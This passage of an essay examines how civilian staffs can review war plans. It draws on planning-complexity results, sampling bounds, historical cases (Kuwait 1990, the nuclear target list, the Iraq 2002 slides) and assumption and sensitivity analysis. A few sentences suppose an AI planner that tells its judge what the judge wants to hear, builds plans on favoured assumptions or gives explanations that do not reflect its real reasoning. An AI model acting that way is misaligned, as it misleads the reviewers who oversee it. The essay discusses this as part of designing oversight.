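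The gap disappears because finding a plan of limited size amounts to guessing one and then checking it. The guess accounts for most of the difficulty when checking is easy, but when checking is already PSPACE-complete, adding a guess leaves the problem in the same class.

### Adding an enemy

An enemy, unlike a storm, looks for the weakest point in a plan. Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) analyse one of the simplest cases of planning against an enemy in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification*. In Stackelberg planning, a leader carries out its whole plan, and then a follower looks for a plan of its own. In the basic version, the leader succeeds if the follower can no longer reach its goal. Researchers have applied the model to computer security. In the landing, the coalition would be the leader, and the follower's goal might be to destroy the cranes.

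One winning enemy reply is enough to refute a fixed plan. If an officer points out that a demolition team could reach the cranes through a drainage tunnel on day 2, a program can play out that reply and confirm that it works. But to approve the plan, the reviewer must rule out every reply, and an enemy with 10 options at each of 8 steps has 100 million possible replies.

When both sides' plans are short, checking the leader's plan is coNP-complete, because a winning reply is a short proof that the plan fails. Behnke and Steinmetz show that finding such a plan is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy that covers deciding whether some choice holds up against every reply. Most computer scientists think Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder than those in NP, which involve deciding only whether a suitable choice exists. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even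 Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the facts or about what actions will do also raises planning to the second level, even when plans are short.

If plans can be of any length, checking a plan is as hard as making one. Behnke and Steinmetz prove that Stackelberg planning is then PSPACE-complete, and their proof uses a case in which the leader has no actions. The leader's only possible plan is to do nothing, so all the difficulty lies in checking that the follower cannot win.

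They also find conditions under which checking a plan is still easier than finding one. If every action changes only one fact and never requires a fact to be false, a computer can quickly decide whether the follower can win, so checking the leader's plan takes polynomial time, while finding it is NP-complete. Real enemies have more complicated options, but a narrow question about them, such as whether any demolition team can reach the cranes by road, may be simple enough to check completely.

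| Kind of problem | Checking a given plan | Finding a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts, no enemy, short plans | P | NP-complete |
| Known facts, no enemy, any length | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Chance, short plans without loops | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |
| Short plans with loops, with or without chance | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One enemy reply, short plans | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
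| One enemy reply, any length | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A war has many exchanges of moves, and allowing more of them generally makes both checking and finding harder.

These results suggest that a reviewer can guard against wrongly rejecting a plan more easily than against wrongly approving one. A staff that could never have thought of the drainage tunnel can still confirm the flaw once someone describes it, so it can reject the plan for a good reason. It has no equivalent way to confirm that a plan is sound. Approval usually rests on having searched for a winning reply and found none, so its value depends on how good the search was.

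### What random sampling can settle

The results about chance concern exact answers, but a reviewer rarely needs to know whether the landing succeeds 50.001 percent of the time or 49.999 percent. An approximate answer takes much less computation. A computer can play through the plan once, drawing a random number wherever the outcome is uncertain. Littman and colleagues note that it can do each step efficiently even when there are too many situations to list. The share of successes over many such runs is an estimate of the plan's value.

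An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 gives a number of independent runs that is always enough:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the accepted risk of falling outside it. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence, both are 0.05 and n is 738. The size of the plan does not appear in the formula, so 738 runs are enough for both the two-step air strike and a landing with thousands of steps. For the strike, whose true value is 37.5 percent, the estimate would fall between 32.5 and 42.5 percent at least 95 times in 100. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes 18,445 runs.

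Rare disasters take more runs to find. Suppose that in one run out of a thousand, the tankers and the fighters miss each other and the landing force loses its air cover. A staff that makes 738 runs has only a 52 percent chance of seeing this at least once. The chance of missing it in n runs is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n reaches 2,995. To get the same 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that happens once in a million runs, the staff would need about three million runs. A fast simulator can make that many, which is far more than officers could play out around a map.

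These figures describe how often the failure happens when nobody is trying to cause it, so they don't hold against an enemy who is looking for it. Suppose the enemy has 40 yes-or-no choices to make, and exactly one of the roughly one trillion combinations defeats the landing. If a computer picks the enemy's choices at random, a million runs have about one chance in a million of including that combination. The staff would almost certainly see a success rate of 100 percent, even though the landing would fail every time if the enemy's planners found the combination and used it. The reviewer needs a search that aims for the failure, as those planners would, and even that gives no guarantee unless it covers every possible enemy reply.

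### Worst cases and the model of the world

These classifications describe the hardest cases. A PSPACE-complete problem has some cases that no known method solves quickly, but it may also have many easy ones. Littman and colleagues cite early experiments in which random PP problems behaved much like random NP problems, which they took as a sign that practical methods developed for NP might also work on PP. A plan with few units and few uncertainties may also be small enough for a computer to examine every path and every reply. A staff cannot learn from the theorems whether its own plan is one of the easy cases.

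The same limits apply to AI planners. If a planner produces a landing plan in ten minutes and reports that no enemy response can defeat it, either the case was easy or the planner tried only some of the responses. A reviewer can ask which responses it tried and have a program replay them.

All of these checks also assume the formal description of the world is correct, so a program would approve the landing plan even if the enemy had blown up the cranes the night before.

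## What civilian reviewers have caught and missed

Civilians who review real war plans have rarely had a formal description of the plan or a program to check it. They have relied on briefings, maps, their own knowledge and whatever expert help they could find. Three American cases are documented in enough detail to show how well they did.

### The frontal attack on Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the United States sent forces to Saudi Arabia to keep the Iraqi army from going further. By autumn, the United States was considering how to drive the Iraqis out of Kuwait. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander in the region, first proposed attacking "up the middle", straight at the Iraqi troops.

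Henry Rowen, a Stanford academic then serving as an assistant secretary of defense, gives his side of what followed in *Inchon in the Desert*, published in The National Interest. He warned Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, that the attack could become another Charge of the Light Brigade, the British cavalry charge into Russian guns in 1854. He also worried that Iraq could fire Scud missiles at Israeli cities, and that Arab governments might leave the coalition if Israel struck back. Nobody had a way to stop the missiles. Israel lay outside Schwarzkopf's area of command, and Rowen says the general never took the threat to it very seriously.

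Rowen then proposed his own plan, which was to occupy Iraq's Western Desert as far as Jordan and the Euphrates. Iraq could reach Israel with Scuds only from that area and kept few troops there. Rowen had read histories of the Arabs on a week's holiday in France, and they persuaded him that forces could cross the desert quickly. Cheney told him to set up a small planning cell and tell no one else.

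Dale Vesser, a retired Army lieutenant general, headed the cell, which called its plan Operation Scorpion. The main difficulty was supply. The Jordanian border was about 500 miles from the western edge of the coalition's positions. Wheeled supply vehicles could not cross the sand, so they would have to keep to the roads. Many of the 65-ton tanks would break down if they drove the whole way, and transporters strong enough to carry them were scarce. Rowen had hoped to take the desert within 24 hours, a goal he later called too optimistic. Vesser estimated that the operation needed 200,000 more troops, which would nearly double the force. Rowen thought that estimate was too cautious.

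Cheney took the idea to President George H. W. Bush and pressed it on Schwarzkopf and on General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Both generals opposed it as too hard to supply and of doubtful strategic value. Schwarzkopf later wrote that the plan "was as bad as it possibly could be". But the frontal attack was dropped too. According to Rowen, Powell knew that a frontal attack was unacceptable and ordered a new plan, in which part of the force would swing west around the Iraqi army in Kuwait. The journalist Peter Baker, quoted by 911plus, says that Cheney ordered the new plan. The coalition carried it out in 1991, and it worked very well, though the swing west was much shorter than the one Rowen wanted.

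Rowen recognised a poor plan, but the generals thought his replacement was unworkable. This is not good evidence that judging is easier than producing, because he judged a broad concept but tried to produce a detailed plan. The frontal attack was a concept simple enough to draw as an arrow on a map, and Rowen could produce a concept too. His idea of going west survived, in a reduced form, in the final plan. He needed a general's help with the detailed work on fuel, roads and transporters, and he would probably have needed the same help to check another planner's version of it. The civilians could therefore judge and produce broad concepts, but there is no sign that they could do either with the details on their own.

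The verdicts may also have been wrong. Rowen admits that he and his colleagues overestimated the Iraqi troops in Kuwait, and their fear of heavy casualties rested partly on that estimate. The coalition never tried the frontal attack, so nobody knows how many casualties it would have caused. In Scorpion's case, a civilian's team wrote the plan and generals reviewed it. Rowen says the generals had motives besides supply, above all a wish to win quickly and avoid getting stuck in Iraq. They may have been right about the tank transporters, but their objections do not prove that the plan would have failed.

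The civilians' political worry was justified. Iraq fired Scuds at Israel, and Rowen believes coalition aircraft probably did not destroy a single mobile launcher. Israel stayed out of the war, which he attributes to political skill, luck or both. The civilians had identified this weakness months earlier, but it was still in the plan the generals carried out.

Scorpion was still a useful way to review the official plan. Rowen says Schwarzkopf came to see he could not "beat something with nothing". Once Cheney had an alternative, the generals had to produce a better plan than the frontal attack, even though they never accepted his.

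### The nuclear target list

From 1960 the United States had one plan for nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. Officers at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and long-range missiles, chose the targets and decided how many weapons to aim at each.

In *Rethinking Nuclear Policy*, Kaplan (2016) explains how the officers' rules increased the number of weapons. They required a 90 percent probability of destroying some valuable targets and 98 percent for others. Suppose each weapon independently has a 70 percent chance of destroying a target. Two weapons give 91 percent, which meets the lower standard. Three give 97.3 percent, which just misses the higher one, so the planner needs four, twice as many weapons for a standard 8 percentage points higher.

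By the 1980s, U.S. nuclear planners were saying they did not have enough warheads. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2011), a commentary on an official documentary, attributes this to the severe standards they applied. A civilian who heard only the conclusion could easily have taken it as a reason to buy more weapons. A reviewer needed both the standards and the target list to see that the standards had created the shortage.

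Franklin Miller, a civilian official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led the effort to examine the plan behind the summary. In its review of Kaplan's book *The Bomb*, the Arms Control Association credits Miller and a group of Pentagon civilians with a successful campaign for deep cuts. Reforms between 1985 and 1988 made the plan follow presidential guidance more closely, and a fuller review began in about 1989, while Cheney was secretary of defense.

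This time the civilians saw the target list itself and the number of weapons aimed at each target. Kaplan writes that they found the list "wildly inflated", because many of the places on it did not need to be targets and many others did not need so many weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* gives examples, including reserve airstrips and alternative command posts with nobody in them. Planners had assigned four or more weapons to some underground command centres.

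The same article says that the plan assigned about 12,000 weapons to about 8,500 targets in the Soviet bloc, an average of only 1.4 per target. But the planners had aimed 69 warheads at a single radar near Moscow, according to Bruce Blair, a former SAC officer whose figure appears in Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017). A reviewer could study the totals at length without suspecting this.

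Even experienced officers needed to see the detail. General Lee Butler had run strategic planning for the Joint Chiefs and had pushed to reform the targeting. But when he took over SAC in 1991 and received a briefing on the attacks planned against Moscow's missile defences, he could hardly believe it.

The review removed well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that by January 1992 the Pentagon had cut the number of nuclear targets by more than a third since the fall of the Berlin Wall. Kaplan, citing Butler's memoir, reports that the number of weapons the plan required fell from 10,000 to 5,888. The starting figures of 10,000 and 12,000 come from different sources, and neither explains the difference. The civilians thought 5,888 was still too many but accepted it as a compromise.

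Not all of these cuts corrected mistakes. About 1,000 of the targets were in eastern European countries that had just stopped being enemies. A Bulgarian steel mill that was a pointless target in 1990 might have been a reasonable one in 1985. If the review removed 1,000 to 2,000 targets in all, the doubtful ones inside the Soviet Union may have numbered from a few hundred to about a thousand.

The civilians also had military support, so they did not have to overrule a united military. The Los Angeles Times says that military leaders asked for the review, and the Joint Chiefs endorsed its results. Kaplan describes civilian analysts taking control of the plan from the military. Both accounts can be true, since many senior officers wanted change and SAC's planners had spent decades adding targets as the country built more warheads.

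This plan was also easier to review than most. As with Maven's ranked list of targets, a reviewer could remove many entries without affecting the rest. Whether a command post is empty is a factual question, and a reviewer can ask whether to target it with a warhead without knowing how to plan a nuclear war.

The attacks on missile defences were harder to judge, because the planners meant them to clear the way for other missiles. In 1968 SAC had assigned more than 100 Minuteman missiles, over 10 percent of its long-range missile force, to this task. Two years earlier, Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff had written that a very small number of missiles carrying decoys and chaff (strips that confuse radar) could probably overwhelm the defences around Moscow. Those defences could in fact deal with only six or seven incoming missiles. A reviewer would have had to trust the decoys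 to remove SAC's missiles from the task, and a mistake could have weakened the rest of the attack.

Reviewers without Miller's access could do much less. When the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined nuclear targeting, the Pentagon withheld the policy documents and the details of the plan. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991) describes how officers chose targets, but the auditors had little means of verifying the results.

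Even inside the government, the civilians' advantage did not last. US Strategic Command replaced SAC in June 1992 and produced its own study of the forces it needed the next year. Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) concludes that this study largely determined the outcome of the 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a broad official review of nuclear policy. Few people in the White House or Congress had read the war plan, which made it hard for either to challenge the command's analysis.

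### The Iraq slides

In November 2001 President George W. Bush asked his secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld, about plans for war with Iraq. The existing plan called for more than 380,000 troops. General Tommy Franks, the head of US Central Command, and his staff revised it repeatedly over the following year. Battle and Blanton (2007), in *TOP SECRET POLO STEP*, published slides that Franks's planners had prepared in 2002 for briefings to Bush, Rumsfeld and other leaders.

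The slides from August 2002 list as key assumptions that the State Department would promote a "broad-based, credible provisional government" before the invasion began, that Iraqi troops would stay in their garrisons and not fight the Americans, and that Saddam Hussein's government had some capability in weapons of mass destruction. The planners described the length of the phase after the fighting as "unknown", but also as "months".

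The planners also drew up a timetable for leaving. Gulf News' *US planned 2006 Iraq exit* describes a slide that showed American ground forces falling from 270,000 to 5,000 within 45 months of the invasion, by December 2006. The planners labelled these numbers "notional", meaning illustrative. According to Salon's *The Pentagon plan for Iraq* (2007), about 140,000 American troops were in Iraq that December.

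Civilians had helped shape the plan they were judging. According to one slide, the president and the secretary of defense directed the planning, which was limited to "a very small group". Rumsfeld pressed for a smaller force and a faster start. Franks lowered his estimate to 275,000 troops in December 2001, and by April 2002 he was proposing to start the war with 180,000 and build up to 250,000. In May he presented a version that could start with two Army brigades and one Marine unit while the rest were still on their way.

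The leaders had many chances to ask questions. Battle and Blanton's chronology, which relies on later books and Franks's memoir, lists seven briefings for Bush between December 2001 and September 2002. At the last one, Bush asked whether they could win, and Franks answered, "Absolutely." He was right if winning meant defeating the Iraqi army. Battle and Blanton quote the journalist Michael Gordon and the retired general Bernard Trainor, who call that the least demanding part of the war and argue that the leaders spent the least time on the hardest part, securing and rebuilding the country.

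Gordon and Trainor also point out a contradiction. The administration suspected that hundreds of sites in Iraq held weapons of mass destruction, and one of its reasons for the war was to keep such weapons from terrorists. But the invading force had nowhere near enough troops to secure the sites and the country's long borders. A civilian reviewer could have caught this by asking how many soldiers would guard each site and adding up the answers.

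After a briefing in August 2002, Colin Powell, then secretary of state, called Franks to express concern about the size of the force, and he told Bush that Bush would become "the proud owner of 25 million people". But Powell was a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs and could have written a war plan himself, so his doubts are weak evidence of what an ordinary civilian reviewer could have noticed.

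The leaders later accepted one correction. In December 2002 Lieutenant General David McKiernan argued for a larger invading force, and by the end of the month Rumsfeld had essentially agreed. The August slides show which assumptions the leaders had been given seven months before the invasion in March 2003, but they are not the final plan and cannot show what the leaders believed by then.

Secrecy kept the number of possible critics small. After the military analyst William Arkin revealed the planning programme's code name in June 2002, Franks and Rumsfeld ordered an investigation in which more than 1,000 military and contractor personnel were questioned. Useful work already existed from 1999, when Franks's predecessor, General Anthony Zinni, held an exercise to explore what might follow an invasion. *US Military Had Different Strategy Ahead Of Iraq War* (Kniazkov, 2006) reports that the military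 had drawn up a blueprint for a successful occupation four years before the war, but that many of its key elements were never used.

Slides may have made the assumptions easier to accept. McKiernan later complained that commanders briefed Washington in PowerPoint, and that he then received slides instead of a proper order or plan. A slide can mention a credible provisional government in one line, but a written plan would have had an obvious gap unless it covered who would lead that government and why Iraqis would obey it.

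### Access, time, independence and belief

| | Gulf War, 1990 | Nuclear plan, from about 1989 | Iraq, 2001–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The concept, plus their own planning cell | The target list and the weapons aimed at each target | Repeated briefings with slides |
| Time | Weeks | About two years, after earlier reforms | About sixteen months |
| Independence | A separate team with a rival plan | A separate civilian team with support from senior officers | The leaders who pressed for a smaller force also judged the plan |
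| Reviewers' beliefs | Feared heavy casualties and Scud attacks | Suspected that the list was too long | Wanted a small, fast invasion |
| Result | The generals dropped the frontal attack, but the Scud problem remained | Large cuts in targets and weapons | Leaders accepted poor assumptions about the aftermath |

The time reviewers had explains little of what they caught or missed. Rowen objected to the frontal attack within weeks, while the Iraq plan's reviewers had sixteen months and still did not see what was wrong with its account of the aftermath. Access was decisive in the nuclear review because the errors were deep in the target list. But the most damaging Iraq assumptions were printed on the slides, and thousands of pages of annexes would not have helped a reader who found the line about a provisional government plausible.

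The reviewers differed most clearly in what they wanted. Miller's team and Rowen had not asked for the plans they criticised. Rumsfeld had pressed Franks for a leaner force, so finding the force too small would have meant faulting his own instructions. His questions about numbers and speed were demanding, but they pushed the plan towards what he already favoured.

This weakens the idea that civilians reliably check the political parts of a plan. The slides gave the State Department the job of promoting a provisional government, and whether Iraqis would accept one was a political question. The civilians were the right people to test the assumption that Iraqis would, but their leaders did not much want to find it false.

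An AI planner could make the problem worse. If a leader tells it to assume a short occupation, it can produce a detailed and consistent plan in minutes, with every troop movement correctly timed. The plan may look like independent evidence that the occupation will be short, even though it was built on that assumption. A system that has learned to produce plans its judge approves of might make the assumption without being told to.

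The three cases differ in at least four ways, so nobody can say how much independence alone would have helped. The nuclear reviewers had nearly every advantage, including the end of the Cold War, which made large cuts much easier to accept. Bias against a plan can also distort a reviewer's judgment as much as bias in its favour. Rowen was independent of Schwarzkopf, but he was attached to Scorpion, his own plan, and he still overestimated the Iraqi army.

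### Human planners and famous cases

The planners could explain their reasoning, and the reviewers often knew what mistakes planners like them tended to make. Rowen could ask Vesser why Scorpion needed another 200,000 troops, and Powell could telephone Franks. Miller's team had good reason to suspect that the target list was padded, because the organisation that wrote it had for decades found new targets as new warheads arrived. An AI planner has no career or service loyalty that would help reviewers guess where its errors lie, and its explanations may not describe what led it to the plan.

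Famous cases are also a poor guide to how often reviewers succeed. The National Security Archive asked for documents on Iraq troop levels in 2004, when the size of the force was already a public controversy. People rarely request the slides for an operation that went smoothly. Failures such as the Bay of Pigs, the 1961 landing in Cuba that civilian leaders approved, also attract historians. The public often learns of successes from people who took part in them, as with Rowen's article and Butler's memoir, or because they make a good story, as when civilian analysts in the 1960s challenged the official count of Soviet divisions.

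Most reviews of contingency plans stay secret and most of the plans are never used, so nobody can work out a rate of false approvals or false rejections from the few reviews that become public. Of these three cases, only the Iraq plan was used in a war in roughly the form that civilians had accepted. The coalition never launched the frontal attack or Operation Scorpion, and the nuclear war never happened. The evidence that civilians judged well in the other two cases is mostly that experienced officers came to agree with them.

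## Testing assumptions and running sensitivity analyses

Franklin Miller's team found the excess in the nuclear plan by looking at what the planners had put into it. A civilian staff can examine any plan this way, because every plan depends on inputs such as the enemy's strength, the number of tankers and a neighbouring country's goodwill. The staff can check many of these inputs against outside evidence. If it has a model of the plan, it can also change the inputs and see when the plan stops working.

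### Working through the assumptions

The staff first lists the assumptions the planner has stated. It asks which would cause the plan to fail if they were false, and which could turn out false during the plan's life. It then looks for evidence on each assumption from someone other than the planner.

These steps come from assumption-based planning, a method that James Dewar and three colleagues developed for the US Army at RAND, a research institute. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it fail in the period the plan covers. Dewar's 2002 book of the same title uses the term "load-bearing".

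Marshall (2011), in *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution*, quotes joint doctrine, which defines a fact as information known to be true, such as the verified location of enemy forces, and an assumption as a supposition. Dewar and colleagues treat even "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" as an assumption, though it sounds like a fact, because somebody estimated the number indirectly. A civilian staff should also treat such estimates as assumptions, since an AI planner can give a guess to four digits as easily as a measurement.

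Suppose the planner of the island landing states 15 assumptions. As first written, the plan could not work without the tankers, but the planner has since added a branch. If the neighbour refuses its airfield, the fighters can protect the ships for only 12 hours a day, and the ships unload only in those hours. That halves the supplies. Military advisers tell the staff that the coalition needs at least 7,000 troops ashore to take the capital. Six of the 15 assumptions might look like this:

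| Assumption | If it alone is false | Could it be false? | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tide on day 1 is high enough for landing craft | The plan fails | Hardly | Published tide tables |
| The garrison has at most 3,000 troops | The plan fails | Yes | A second intelligence estimate, officials who fled the city |
| Enemy reinforcements need at least 20 days | The plan fails | Yes | Satellite photographs of the enemy's ports |
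| The port's cranes survive | The pier and beaches supply 10,000 troops | Yes | Engineers who have worked there |
| The neighbour lends its airfield | The port and beaches supply 12,000 troops | Yes | The embassy, opposition parties |
| A soldier uses at most 100 kg a day | At 140 kg, the port and beaches still supply all 15,000 | Yes | Records of earlier operations |

The staff can ignore the tide and spend its time on the garrison and the reinforcements. The answers in the third column depend on how long the plan has to last. The neighbour's government may be certain to survive the 20-day operation, but a contingency plan can go unused for two years, and there may be an election in that time.

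Dewar and colleagues applied the method to an Army concept for future fighting and found 23 assumptions, only four of which they judged vulnerable over the next 25 to 30 years. They suggest looking for assumptions in a plan's choices more than in its promises, because a planner who chooses one option over another must believe something about the world that makes it the better choice. If the plan sends only 4,000 troops ashore on day 1, the staff can ask what would have to be true for 4,000 to be enough.

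For each assumption that stays doubtful, Dewar and colleagues recommend choosing a signpost that would warn of its failure, and looking for ways to prevent the failure or prepare for it. Loading the floating pier onto the first ships prepares for the loss of the port. If loading takes ten days and the staff expects only two days' warning, the coalition has to load the pier before any warning comes. Preparing for a failure can also make it more likely. If the coalition openly negotiates for a second airfield, the neighbour may conclude that the coalition doubts its promise, and start to doubt it too.

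There is little evidence that the method improves plans. Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term could prove that it does, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful.

### The count of Soviet divisions

In the 1960s, civilian analysts in the Pentagon questioned the estimate that the Soviet Union had 175 army divisions. The estimate had shaped Western strategy for years. It made NATO, the Western alliance, seem hopelessly outnumbered on the ground, so NATO relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference.

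Alain Enthoven, an economist, ran the Systems Analysis Office under Robert McNamara. He and K. Wayne Smith later described its work in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). In an interview with the American broadcaster WGBH, Enthoven gave the figures that made him suspicious. The last row of the table comes from dividing those figures.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers in the army | About 2 million | About 1 million |
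| Divisions | 175 | 16 |
| Soldiers in the army per division | 11,400 | 62,500 |

Official charts matched US and Soviet divisions one for one, though a division plainly meant something different in each army. The US Army said it needed 30,000 soldiers, including artillery, engineers and other support, to keep one division in Europe in peacetime, and 45,000 in war. Enthoven's analysts found that Soviet divisions were less than half as large. Enthoven says that when they counted soldiers, guns and tanks instead of divisions, they found that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had about the same number of soldiers in central Europe.

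According to a history published by the CIA, McNamara wrote to the director of central intelligence in early 1963 that he could not understand how the Soviets could afford so many well-equipped divisions when the United States could not afford half as many. By then the official estimate had fallen to about 80 combat-ready divisions and 65 that needed many more troops, but it still allowed for a large expansion within 30 days. A joint team from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discarded all earlier positions and started again, using satellite photographs and documents from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West.

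The team concluded that the Soviets had between 115 and 135 divisions, of which 22 to 45 were skeletons with few troops. It found no basis for an earlier claim that they could raise another 125 divisions in 30 days. The Soviet army was still larger than NATO's ground forces in many respects.

The new count met resistance. By his own account in American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven faced officers who were used to counting units and many people who thought it safest to overestimate an enemy. He says that some saw a large enemy as a way to get more forces, and that others suspected him of trying to disarm America. In September 1963, Admiral George Anderson, who had recently retired as head of the Navy, objected more generally to McNamara's civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* quotes him as saying that the Pentagon was using specialists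 as experts outside their fields, and that they tended to draw conclusions "before all the evidence has been examined".

Anderson's point applies here, though he was not talking about divisions. The Soviets could fill a skeleton division with reservists and send it into a later stage of a war, so a peacetime count of soldiers could make their army look too small, just as a count of divisions made it look too big. The analysts needed military knowledge to judge how much a skeleton division was worth. They could find the contradiction with one line of arithmetic, but finding the right number took spies, satellites and professional intelligence officers. In 1969 the CIA was still uncertain about the divisions' support units.

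McNamara also had a stake in the answer, because he wanted NATO to build stronger non-nuclear forces. He complained that the estimates were making allies despair of ever having enough. If he was right, the allies had made a false rejection, dismissing non-nuclear defence as hopeless because of an inflated count.

### Changing one input at a time

A wrong input matters only if correcting it would change the decision. Sensitivity analysis tests this by changing a plan's inputs and recording what happens to the result. The staff needs a model for this, which can be as simple as a spreadsheet. For the supply of the landing, one formula is enough:

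T = 1,000 × Q × (h / 24) / c

T is the number of troops the coalition can supply, Q is the tonnage it could unload in a full day, h is the hours a day that fighters protect the ships, and c is the kilograms of supplies each soldier uses a day. If everything goes as planned, Q is 2,400 (the port plus the beaches), h is 24 and c is 100. The coalition could then supply 24,000 troops, more than the 15,000 it has.

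The simplest form of the analysis changes one input and leaves the others alone:

| Change | Troops supplied |
|---|---|
| Port lost (Q = 1,000) | 10,000 |
| Tankers lost (h = 12) | 12,000 |
| Higher consumption (c = 140) | All 15,000 |

None of these changes takes the force below 7,000, so the plan seems safe. The staff can also calculate the value at which the plan would fail. With everything else as planned, consumption would have to reach 343 kg a day. Knowing this threshold is often more useful than having a precise estimate, because a logistician who can't say whether soldiers will use 100 kg or 120 kg may be quite sure that they won't use 343 kg.

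But the breaking point changes when something else has gone wrong. For example, if the enemy has wrecked the port, the plan fails at 143 kg, which is much easier to imagine in heavy fighting. Changing one input at a time never shows this because it leaves the port working.

### Pairs of failures and common causes

If the coalition loses both the port and the tankers, it can unload only 500 tonnes a day and supply only 5,000 troops, and the plan fails. The plan can still work if the coalition loses just one of them, but a list of separate assumptions does not show that it must keep at least one.

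The obvious remedy is to test combinations, but their number grows quickly. With 15 assumptions there are:

| Failures at once | Combinations |
|---|---|
| One | 15 |
| Two | 105 |
| Three | 455 |
| Any number, including none | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |

Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider failed assumptions one at a time, except for combinations that clearly matter, because M assumptions can fail in 2ᴹ − 1 combinations and studying them all would stall the planning. This was sensible for people who had to imagine each failure and write a response to it. With 15 assumptions, a computer that takes one second per case can test all 32,768 cases, including the one where none fails, in about nine hours.

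Testing only single failures is also risky because several assumptions often fail at once. If each of the 15 assumptions has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, at least one fails 79 percent of the time and two or more fail 45 percent of the time.

In the landing, the plan fails if any one of three assumptions is wrong (the tide, the garrison or the reinforcements). Of the 105 pairs, 39 include at least one of these and so also make it fail. Suppose the model shows that, of the other 66 pairs, only the port and the tankers make the plan fail when both assumptions are wrong. The staff would then have a specific danger to investigate, and would have found it without knowing anything about tankers.

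How much the staff should worry depends on whether the two failures are connected. If the port and the tankers each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent of the time. But the same enemy missiles could wreck the port and frighten the neighbour into closing its airfield. If this happens 8 percent of the time, and separate causes bring each failure up to 10 percent, both fail about 8 percent of the time. If they always fail together, the figure is 10 percent, ten times what the staff would get by multiplying.

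A planner that reports a 1 percent risk of two failures happening together may have assumed, without saying so, that they are independent. The reviewer can ask it to name an event that would cause both.

### Sobol indices

When a plan has many uncertain inputs, a table of their combinations is long and hard to read. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and summarises how much each contributes to the uncertainty in the result, usually with Sobol indices.

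Let Y be the result and X₁, X₂ and so on the inputs. The variance of Y, written Var(Y), measures how widely the result varies. The first-order index of input i is

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average result when Xᵢ has a particular value and everything else varies. If this average moves a lot as Xᵢ changes, the input matters by itself. The total index is

Sₜᵢ = E[ Var(Y | X₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

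X₋ᵢ stands for every input except Xᵢ. The total index is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when the staff knows all the other inputs, so it includes every effect Xᵢ has in combination with them. An input with a total index of zero has no effect on the variance, whatever values the other inputs take.

The calculation for the port and tanker assumptions fits on half a page. Suppose that each fails 10 percent of the time, independently of the other, and that the other 13 assumptions hold. Let Y be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails.

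- **Variance of the result:** the plan succeeds 99 percent of the time, so Var(Y) = 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099.
- **First-order index of the port:** the success rate is 100 percent if the port survives and 90 percent if it does not. The variance of those two averages is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.0009, and 0.0009 / 0.0099 is about 0.09.
- **Total index of the port:** if the tankers fly, the plan succeeds whatever happens to the port, so no variance remains. If they don't, which happens 10 percent of the time, the port decides the result and the remaining variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The average is 0.009, and 0.009 / 0.0099 is about 0.91.

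The tankers have the same two indices. The gap between 0.09 and 0.91 shows that nearly all of the port's importance depends on what else has failed. A staff that saw only the first-order figures might think the port hardly matters.

The indices need a probability for every input, and the planner may be the only source of those probabilities. The standard formulas also assume that the inputs are independent, so the results are misleading if the same missiles threaten both the port and the airfield. An assumption that the planner considers almost certain gets a low index, even if the plan would fail if it were false. If the planner is wrong about how certain it is, the low ranking steers the staff away from an assumption they should check.

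### Searching many futures

Robust decision making avoids some of these problems because it does not start with probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). The analyst runs a plan through many possible futures, finds those in which it fails, and looks for a simple description of what they have in common. The analyst then changes the plan to deal with those conditions and runs it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in most futures, even if another would do better in the most likely one. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* mentions that the method has been used to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

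Real applications may use thousands of futures, but 32 are enough to show how it works. Suppose the port is either open or lost, the fighters protect the ships for 12, 16, 20 or 24 hours a day, and each soldier uses 80, 100, 120 or 140 kg. If the port is open, the coalition can always supply at least 8,500 troops, so the plan never fails. If the port is lost, it can supply these numbers:

| Use per soldier | 12 hours | 16 hours | 20 hours | 24 hours |
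|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 6,250 | 8,330 | 10,420 | 12,500 |
| 100 kg | 5,000 | 6,670 | 8,330 | 10,000 |
| 120 kg | 4,170 | 5,560 | 6,940 | 8,330 |
| 140 kg | 3,570 | 4,760 | 5,950 | 7,140 |

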